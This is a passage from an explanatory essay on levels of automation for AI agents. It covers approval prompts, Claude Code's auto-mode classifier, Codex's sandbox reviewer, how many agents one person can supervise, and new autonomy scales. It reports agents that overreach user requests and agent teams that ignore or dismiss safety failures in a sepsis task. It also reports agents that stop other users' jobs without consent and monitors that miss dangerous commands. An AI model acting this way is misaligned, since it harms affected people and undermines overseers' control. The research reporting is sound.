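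q > 0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 0.29

So even a filter that missed 70 percent of the dangerous commands would do slightly better than asking about every command, at least late in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a computer model of a reviewer who tires. In that model, the safest policy asks about fewer actions than it could.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent as it handled emails, purchases and files over a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a model reviewed the actions for a second group, and a third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

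People who reviewed every action themselves blocked roughly 60 percent of the overreach. The model's review blocked about 54 percent, and standing rules blocked 40 percent. The study was too small to tell the first two figures apart. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this did not make people more careful. Most had chosen "ask" for most kinds of action, then said yes when the agent asked.

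Yan's 60 percent and Anthropic's 13.6 percent can't be compared directly because the tasks were too different. Yan's participants had only 18 prompts, written in everyday language, and more than a third described something the agent should not have done. Anthropic's testers had one bad command hidden among many good ones. A person's ability to stop an agent depends heavily on such conditions, but level 5 covers both experiments.

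### Experts and high-stakes work

The testers were professionals, but the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose from a mistake. The 13.6 percent therefore measures routine approval, which auto mode replaces in most sessions. It doesn't estimate how an engineer would do when changing her own company's payment database, because the study had no group like her. She knows what the command should look like and what damage a mistake would do.

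Even experts may not judge independently, however. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in statistical analysis to work through a dataset with a coding agent. At four points, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable methods the agent would favour. The specialists went with the agent's choice 86 percent of the time. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The result suggests that an expert's approval may be less of a second opinion than it seems, much as operators in earlier simulator experiments often accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis. It doesn't measure how often experts would fail to catch dangerous commands, because both methods were reasonable and following the agent was not a mistake.

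Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would mislead if the systems flagged manual and auto sessions for different reasons.

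In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article of the same name, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) finds the main conclusion convincing and agrees that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the classifier let through 11 percent of dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which limits the damage regardless of who approves the commands.

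Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In auto mode, a user can write a rule that forces an approval prompt for particular commands. The web shop's programmer could require one for step 7 and leave the rest to the classifier. The release would then be at level 5, and because the session would have very few prompts, the programmer would be more likely to read this one.

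### Run lengths and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, studied how people used Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. It measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then got somewhat shorter.

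The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that users were gradually giving the agent more autonomy, and that the models were capable of more than users permitted. The steady growth fits that conclusion, but a turn can also take longer because the computer is slow or the task is bigger.

Experienced users supervised the agent differently from new ones:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
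|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users had moved many of their sessions from level 5 to level 7, and they stopped the agent partway more often. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that these users were still watching the agent. That is plausible, but the interruptions may have other causes. Someone who approves each command can reject it at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work that needs more correction.

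The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Interrupting is a good way to steer the work, but it is less reliable for preventing a harmful command, which may finish running before anyone has read it.

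Reading the record afterwards takes time too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. People who run several agents at once have even less time for each. At level 7 the system always reports what it has done, but in practice people leave much of this unread.

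### When the agent decides to ask

The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These were the commonest reasons for stopping in Anthropic's February study:

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
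| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An agent that can recognise its own uncertainty should ask more often on harder tasks, but doing so doesn't show that it asks at the right moments. An agent that misunderstands a request without noticing will carry on, like a driverless car that fails to detect that it needs help.

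These stops make the level vary within a session. In step 5, the agent asked about rounding, so the programmer chose between two options. If the agent had simply picked one, the decision would have been at level 7, and the programmer might have found out from the edited file or a customer complaint. The permission mode would have been the same either way. Nobody had thought to set a level for rounding, so the agent determined it by deciding whether to ask.

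In Claude Code, the agent holds part of the allocation authority, which belonged to the pilot on the X-15. Sheridan's scale has no level for a computer that decides whether to consult the person before acting. At Level 9, the closest match, the computer acts first and then decides whether to inform the person.

Anthropic describes an agent's autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Auto mode is one way the product affects autonomy. According to Anthropic's documentation, it nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. Yet the February study had described such questions as a valuable safety property and recommended that developers train models to ask them.

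The classifier checks only whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user allowed, so it wouldn't catch a mistake that a question could have prevented, such as rounding the tax the wrong way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Some of that gain comes from removing prompts that people were barely reading, so little is lost. Any part that comes from Claude asking fewer questions does more harm, because the user loses the chance to correct a misunderstanding early.

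A programmer can bring back some of those questions, for example by telling the agent to ask before it changes how prices are calculated. The classifier also treats a limit stated in the conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block matching actions. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message that stated the limit. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic advises users to put the prohibition in the settings.

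### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a boundary, rather than a list of actions, to determine when it needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex works by default in a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. There it has no network access and can usually change only the current project's files. It needs approval to act outside those limits. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

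In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate agent answers those requests in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Ran outside it after the reviewer approved | 713 |
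| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have answered 720 prompts instead of three. OpenAI says the reviewer usually cuts the number of prompts by a factor of about 200. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases of an agent going too far, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent. This is close to the Claude Code classifier's refusal rate on the testers' commands, though the two companies used different cases.

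Codex's reviewer receives the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, while Claude Code's reviewer receives neither. If the agent tries to cancel job 417, Codex's reviewer can check whether that number came from a real list of jobs. Claude Code's reviewer often can't, but the agent also can't mislead it with a persuasive account of its own actions. A Codex user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer may still refuse the retry.

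Both companies let users adjust the reviewer's rules, but not all companies do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same whoever approves actions. It advises users who see too many requests to adjust those limits first, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve more. The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox needed no approval from a person or a model. They are at level 7, as are commands in Codex's Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, so a mistaken command could erase any file the user can.

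## A team of AI agents under one person

Sheridan and Verplank's table has one human and one computer. In a team of AI agents, most of the proposing, approving and reporting happens between one computer and another. Typically, a coordinating agent splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and merges their results. Suppose the web shop's programmer asks such a team to let customers pay with gift cards:

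1. The coordinator reads the code and proposes a plan with two parts, the checkout page and the database. The programmer approves it.
2. The coordinator gives each part to a worker agent.
3. The checkout worker asks to install a piece of payment software, and the coordinator allows it.
4. The database worker chooses how to store the card balances and tells the coordinator afterwards.
5. The database worker also starts a helper to convert the old customer records. The helper skips 40 damaged records and notes this in a log file.
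6. The coordinator merges the work, runs the tests and sends the programmer a one-page summary.

Each link can have its own level if an agent may take the place of the table's human, as some scales written for AI agents allow:

| Link | Decision | Level on that link | Level for the programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer and coordinator | The plan | 5 | 5 |
| Coordinator and checkout worker | Installing the software | 5 | 9 |
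| Coordinator and database worker | Storing the balances | 7 | 9 |
| Database worker and helper | Skipping the damaged records | 8 | 9 |

The programmer sees only the top link directly and learns of the other three decisions through the summary. The coordinator chooses what the summary includes, which puts those decisions at level 9. So a team that asks for consent to its plan can still make most of its decisions near the fully automated end of the scale.

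Reports of problems also get lost on the way up to the programmer. If nine in ten reports get through each link, the programmer learns of 81 percent of the workers' problems and 73 percent of the helper's.

Who reports to whom depends on the product. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a subagent reports to the conversation that started it, teammates message each other directly, and sessions in a display called agent view report only to the user. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the team feature as experimental, and users have to switch it on.

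### How many agents one person can manage

A programmer who doesn't want to rely on a coordinator can run several agents directly, as in agent view. The limit is then the programmer's attention. Researchers who study how people work with robots have a formula for this limit, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots one person can manage is

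FO = NT / IT + 1

where NT is the neglect time and IT the interaction time. An agent that runs for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention gives 45/5 + 1, or ten agents. While the person deals with one of them, the other nine are running.

In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich compare neglecting a robot to the signal delay between Earth and Mars, except that the operator causes the neglect voluntarily by turning to another robot. Supervisory control began as a way to handle such delays, so it also suits a supervisor who is busy with other robots.

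One person can handle ten agents without delays only if their requests arrive at even intervals. If all ten stop at once, the last one waits 45 minutes. With regular task lengths, this would happen only once, because the agents would restart five minutes apart and stay that way. But real tasks vary in length. If the agents' working times and the person's handling times vary randomly around the same averages (with an exponential distribution, a common assumption in queueing theory), a request waits about 10 minutes on average, and only seven or eight of the ten agents are working at a typical moment. The person is busy 83 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With seven agents, the average wait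 falls to about 5 minutes and the person is busy 64 percent of the time.

The number of agents one person can supervise falls quickly as checks get longer. If each agent runs for 45 minutes and its work takes 15 minutes to check, the formula gives 45/15 + 1, or four agents. Letting agents run for longer doesn't necessarily help, because they also produce more to check. An agent that runs for 90 minutes and needs 10 minutes of attention gives a fan-out of ten, the same as one that runs for 45 minutes and needs 5.

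Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time, WT, to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With a 10-minute wait, this also gives four agents. The figure is cautious, because four agents would keep the person busy less than half the time. It is also an incomplete prediction, because the wait depends on the number of agents.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. Including the waits cut the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on how the computer helped. On average, a drone waited 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another one, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed it needed attention. The smallest cut, 36 percent, came with a level 6 system, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators whose computer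 recommended schedule changes struggled most, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A coding agent that stops to ask a question loses little but time, whereas a drone waiting for its operator may be circling within missile range. For the programmer, the temptation to shorten the checks to clear the queue is probably a greater danger than the delay.

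Neglect time is also harder to measure for AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that supervisory control was built for physical systems with clear ground truth. A stopped robot is easy to spot, but an agent that has misread its instructions can write plausible code for 45 minutes. Olsen and Goodrich gave a similar warning about a robot that seems to be approaching its target while heading into a dead end. If an agent's work typically goes wrong after 10 minutes, its neglect time is 10 minutes even if it keeps running, and the fan-out is three.

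The number of agents a person can manage also depends on how long the person expects each one to work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates this expectation from how long a robot can actually work alone. In the paper's study, the two most common formulas overestimated fan-out, and the paper's own model predicts a larger shortfall as the two times move further apart. A programmer who expects trouble after 15 minutes will check every 15 minutes, and so can manage only four agents, even if each could run for 45.

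Ten agents is well above the number people managed in *ParallelPilot* (2026), a test of a tool for supervising several coding agents. Participants used 3.25 agents at a time on average with the tool, about one more than without it. Most had little experience of working this way, and they had only six tickets to complete, so practised users with more work might manage more agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee reliably, and notes that the number depends on the goal and the field.

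### When agents leave safety to each other

A coordinator seems to avoid this limit, because the person manages only one agent, which manages the rest. The risk is that nobody checks the team's work as a whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams, using five of Anthropic's models. In the two programming tasks, each team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight modules, one for each coder.

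In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to weigh patients' lives against cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating even 27 of them while discharging everyone else would bring the average to $1,445.

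Teams caught fewer cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For the two weaker models it was 5 points or less.

The second task was a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation, although the most popular articles were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, produced a clear gap for Opus 4.1 and smaller or less consistent ones for the other models. A buyer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its model is or how safely the model works alone.

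Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to fix it. Some treated it as another agent's job, and others argued that it didn't need fixing.

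Averaged over the five models, the sepsis gap was 24 points. It shrank to 4 once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap on sepsis, but only 16 percent on the recommender. They may not have caused either gap, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each label.

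The table compares several remedies with the ordinary team. Figures are averages over the five models, in percentage points of the safety score.

| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis | Gain on the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

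The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, set out what the system had to do to be safe. It did not lead to more testing, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable remedy, though it did not fully close the gap on the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. Making every coder responsible for the whole system did not close the gap on the sepsis task.

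Appointing a safety lead need not change the level of automation of any link. The coders can still report to the manager, and the manager to the person. But on the sepsis task, appointing one made more difference than most designers could expect from moving a link up or down Sheridan's scale.

### One agent each or one for everyone

An agent may also have to work alongside agents that serve other people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios in which users competed for something scarce. They compared one shared agent, which served everyone, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. For Claude Opus 5, three of the four settings gave these results:

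| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

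In the fourth setting, friends arranged a shared order or booking, and one of them made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent when teams grew from four agents to sixteen. With the shared orders, the request almost always went out to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. At the clinic, where all the agents could read the same patient notes, teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it for four of the five models.

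A shared agent has the advantage of receiving everyone's requests, but some users would not want that, and some groups have nobody to set one up. Several of the remedies let users keep separate agents and still beat the shared one. In groups of four or eight researchers, adding an agent that ranked the jobs by value was enough. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent. For the shared orders, putting one agent in charge of checkout barely helped. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them rescued 46 percent.

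The level is also ambiguous when an agent's action affects a second user. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. If the agent tells only its own user, the action is at level 7 for that user but close to level 10 for the researcher whose job was stopped or shrunk. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than runs without it, so a score for the whole group would hide the harm to that researcher.

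### Rating every link

Giving each link its own level would at least show the programmer where their consent is no longer required. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) did something similar for drones, using the ten-level scale to rate three nested jobs separately: keeping the vehicle flying, navigating, and managing the mission. Across nine studies, operators handled eight or more vehicles only when the computer did the flying and ran navigation at level 6 or above. The paper assigned these levels after the studies were done and called them approximate. It also merged levels 7 to 10, which removes the differences in what the computer reports to the human that matter most in a chain of agents.

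A rating for each link is also hard to keep up to date. A manager and eight coders have eight links, or 36 if they can all message each other. Agents can add more while they work, as the database worker did by starting a helper. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) therefore proposes checking chains of delegation continuously at run time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires authority to stay contained along every link. For example, if the programmer bars the coordinator from the live website, no helper further down may access it.

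This rule works well against agents that do too much, but the sepsis teams did too little. Their coders mostly kept to their assigned modules, and the most important decision, how many patients to miss to save money, emerged from eight pieces of work. No single link contained that decision, so a rater could give every link a sensible level without ever rating the decision. Links also don't show how agents affect each other through something they share. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, describes puck-collecting robots that get in each other's way as they bring the pucks home, so adding robots can reduce what the group achieves.

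*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that oversight can be overloaded faster than people can intervene, so asking for approval on every link would not solve the problem. The programmer could instead make one agent responsible for the finished gift-card system and require any agent that discovers a loss of customer data to refer it to a person. That instruction would cover the 40 skipped records, provided the coordinator and the database worker passed it on to the helper.

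## Five-level and six-level scales written for AI agents

Since 2023, researchers have written several new scales for AI agents, most with five or six levels. Some measure what the user does, while others measure what the agent can do or whether it recognises its own limits. The same level number is therefore not equivalent across scales, and a single change to a coding agent can move it up one scale and down another.

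### From operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4) and observer (L5). It defines autonomy as how far an agent's developers have designed it to run without its user's involvement. Because developers choose this, the paper treats autonomy as separate from the agent's capability.

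They also separate autonomy from agency, which in their examples depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" uses an example to show that an agent's level of autonomy is a choice. The model, tools and computer stay the same, and the agent gets the same request at all five levels: explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

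1. At L1 the user plans and does the research. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries. It summarises a report at the click of a button, and later suggests completions as the user writes code to chart the data.
2. At L2 the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user leaves the reading and summarising to the agent but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports this and the user decides to skip it. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its work.
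3. At L3 the agent does the planning and most of the work, but asks the user which topics to explore further and whether its sources are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit its work directly or take over.
4. At L4 the agent displays its plan without asking for comments. The user has specified in advance what needs approval, such as login screens. The agent picks the datasets, asks for a password or an access key when it needs one, and skips articles it can't open. Before writing, it asks the user to confirm that the report will be a casual document in bullet points.
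5. At L5 the agent delivers a finished report with analysis and charts. The user can only read a log or press an emergency off switch.

On Sheridan's scale, the plan for this report is at level 1 when the user is an operator (L1), level 5 at L2 and L3, level 7 at L4, and level 8 at L5, where the user has to open the log to see the plan. Sheridan's ten levels don't distinguish L2 from L3 here because they don't record whether a person can take over work in progress.

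The two scales also treat approval differently. Feng and colleagues require a request or an approval before every action at L1, and an approval before consequential actions at L4. Sheridan's scale puts each of those approvals at level 5. The newer scale takes account of how much the agent does between prompts, which matters to someone who uses an agent for a whole afternoon. But it gives the whole job one level, even though the L4 agent asks for approval of the bullet points and picks the datasets itself. The datasets probably affect the conclusions far more than the bullet points do.

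### Scales that bring in ability

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE levels for cars into a scale from A.0 to A.5. At A.2, a person must stay engaged and ready to take control. At A.3, the system does most tasks alone but relies on the person for critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances. SAE rates a car by the role its designers gave the driver, which makes its levels a scale of permission. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is closer to one of ability, because they define autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction.

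They add three more ratings, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity rises as an agent handles goals with more and harder parts, and generality rises with the range of tasks it can do. Four systems come out like this:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
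| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, though AlphaGo can only play Go. The efficacy rating captures that difference, but it is crude. It divides environments into three kinds: simulated, physical, and "mediated", in which the agent affects the world only through people. A coding agent that deletes a shop's customer records fits none of them well, because the records are real and nobody has to act on the agent's output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves suggest the rating may need to include speed, scale and reversibility.

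Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) connect autonomy to capability more directly in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of the tasks people do. The paper's six levels of autonomy begin with no AI, then treat AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. Progress in capability "unlocks" each level. A grammar checker is a tool, while a fully autonomous personal assistant is an agent, which they expected to require AI well beyond the capability standard they call expert.

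The level names are easy to confuse with those on the user-role scale, because "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 here but to the user at L3 there.

Morris and colleagues say that capability doesn't determine the right level of autonomy. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, people would still need manual ones for driving lessons and tests, and when sensors fail. But in practice, people can use a level before the model's capability has "unlocked" it. Claude Code's users, for example, can switch off approval prompts whether or not the model is good enough to justify it.

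The same paper criticises Sheridan's scales for focusing on how much control a designer gives the computer. That description is fair for the short list, but less so for the fuller 1978 table.

### Knowing when to hand back control

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also expands the levels for cars into a scale for agents, from L0 to L5. At L2, a robotic vacuum cleans a room by itself but needs a person's help with new obstacles. At L3, a surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. Unlike the vacuum, the surgical robot decides when to hand back control, so it has to recognise that something is wrong.

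Mirsky mainly argues that AI agents should sometimes refuse commands, just as guide dogs are trained not to lead their handlers into traffic even when told to. To refuse well, an agent has to work out what the person wants and how they plan to get it, then check that plan against a standing goal such as safety. If the plan conflicts with that goal, the agent can propose another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the command. Sheridan's scale has no level for this kind of refusal, or for the blocks that Claude Code's classifier imposes.

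In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), including Mirsky, applied this scale to agents that could send email, run commands without restriction on their own machines and rewrite their own instructions. Despite these permissions, they rated the agents at L2, because the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. Getting stuck and waiting was not enough to qualify an agent for L3. The rating is a judgement, not the result of a separate test of handovers.

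When those agents ran commands on their own, they were at level 7 or higher on Sheridan's scale. Their low "L2" rating is a reason to restrict them, and a manager would be wrong to read it as "closely supervised".

### One coding agent on five scales

The web shop's coding agent shows how much ratings differ between the scales. Suppose it fixes the tax error in auto mode. The programmer approves the plan, answers a question about rounding, and has set a rule that requires approval before the release. The table gives each scale's rating for this session, then the ratings after changing one detail at a time.

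| Scale | Auto mode | The programmer approves every edit and command | Auto mode, but the agent never asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan, for an edit | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Sheridan, for the rounding | About 3 | About 3 | 7 |
| Feng and colleagues | L3 | L1 or L2 | L4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 |
| Morris and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mirsky | L3 | L1 | L2 |

These ratings are judgements, and another careful rater might move several by a level. Most of the ratings fall when the programmer approves every action. The rating on the scale by Morris and colleagues stays at 4 because the agent still leads the work while a person gives feedback.

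If a coding agent picks a rounding method without asking the programmer, the programmer's role changes from consultant to approver, and the agent rises to L4 on the user-role scale. On Mirsky's scale the agent falls to L2, because it no longer recognises a decision that it should hand back. A company that accepted only agents at "L3 or below" would therefore reject this agent if it used the user-role scale and accept it if it used Mirsky's.

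### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried to rate agents by inspecting their code, which avoids the cost and danger of running them. They scored two aspects of impact (the actions an agent can take and the environment it runs in) and three aspects of oversight (how the system directs its agents' interactions, how often it consults a person, and how well people can see what it is doing). Each aspect gets a lower, middle or higher score for autonomy.

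They tested the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Some of the answers are in AutoGen's settings, one of which determines whether the agent asks for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never. "Always" can mean something close to level 5 or level 6 on Sheridan's scale, depending on whether the developer has used a second setting to make the agent continue after a delay if nobody answers.

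Eight of the ten applications got the highest score for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest score for working without consulting a person. GPT-Academic got the highest score for actions, environment and interactions between agents, but it always consulted its user. Averaging its scores would hide both how much it could do and its main safeguard.

Three researchers scored each application. They measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

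κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa measures how far the observed rate of agreement, P, exceeds the rate expected by chance, Pₑ. It was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for consulting people, but only 0.30 for actions. If chance alone would produce agreement 40 percent of the time, a kappa of 0.30 means the raters agreed 58 percent of the time. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness because an agent's possible actions largely determine how much damage it can do. The raters found actions hard to score partly because developers add their own tools and combine AutoGen with other frameworks.

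Code inspection also misses much of what happens between the agent and its user. A person may talk to one agent while that agent runs several others the person doesn't see. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer might depend on what the approved actions do, which the setting for human input doesn't record.

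### Counting the steps

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measure autonomy by the most complex tasks an agent can complete reliably:

autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

Here k is the number of steps in a task, SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks with k steps, and H is the success rate the user requires. To count steps, software groups the agent's clicks and keystrokes into meaningful units. Switching between colour themes, for example, counts as one step, however many clicks it takes. As a check, a language model compared tasks from neighbouring levels and judged the one with more steps to be more complex in 82.6 percent of cases. The count leaves out how much the steps depend on each other and how much the surroundings change, because both are hard to estimate from a task description.

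Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 percent of one-step tasks, 88 percent of two-step tasks, 76 percent of three-step tasks and 82 percent of four-step tasks. If H is 80 percent, its autonomy is 4, although it fails almost a quarter of the three-step tasks. If H is 90 percent, its autonomy is 1. A dip like the one on three-step tasks is plausible, because Wang and colleagues found that agents had trouble gathering information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks. A safer rule would set autonomy at the last level before the success rate first drops below H, which gives 2 when H is 80 percent.

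If an agent is likely, by this measure, to fall short on a whole task, such as writing a machine-learning algorithm, the system recommends splitting the task into smaller ones. But the data come from tests that concentrate on programming, and computer and mathematical jobs account for only 7.6 percent of US employment. Management work is 88 percent digital but makes up 1.4 percent of the test examples, so the measure can't yet give much guidance on an agent for managers.

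The formula does not include approval. An agent that scores 4 keeps that score whether its owner lets it act alone or checks every step, so the formula measures only the autonomy an agent is capable of.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose for their own scale has a similar problem. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and it is at L5 if it reaches the required score. If it falls short, a helper gives approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. This gives the most capable agent the highest level, even if its developers built it to ask before every action. The test is useful for measuring how much help an agent needs, but it contradicts the claim that the level is a design choice. An evaluator could check the design by recording when the agent asks.

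### Certificates and risk tiers

Despite these problems, a short label can be useful. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that researchers and companies still disagree about what an agent is, and cites a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from one. A label such as "You are the approver" would at least make the user's job clear. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a scale in *Data Agents* because people in their field use the same term for both simple database chatbots and supposedly autonomous data scientists.

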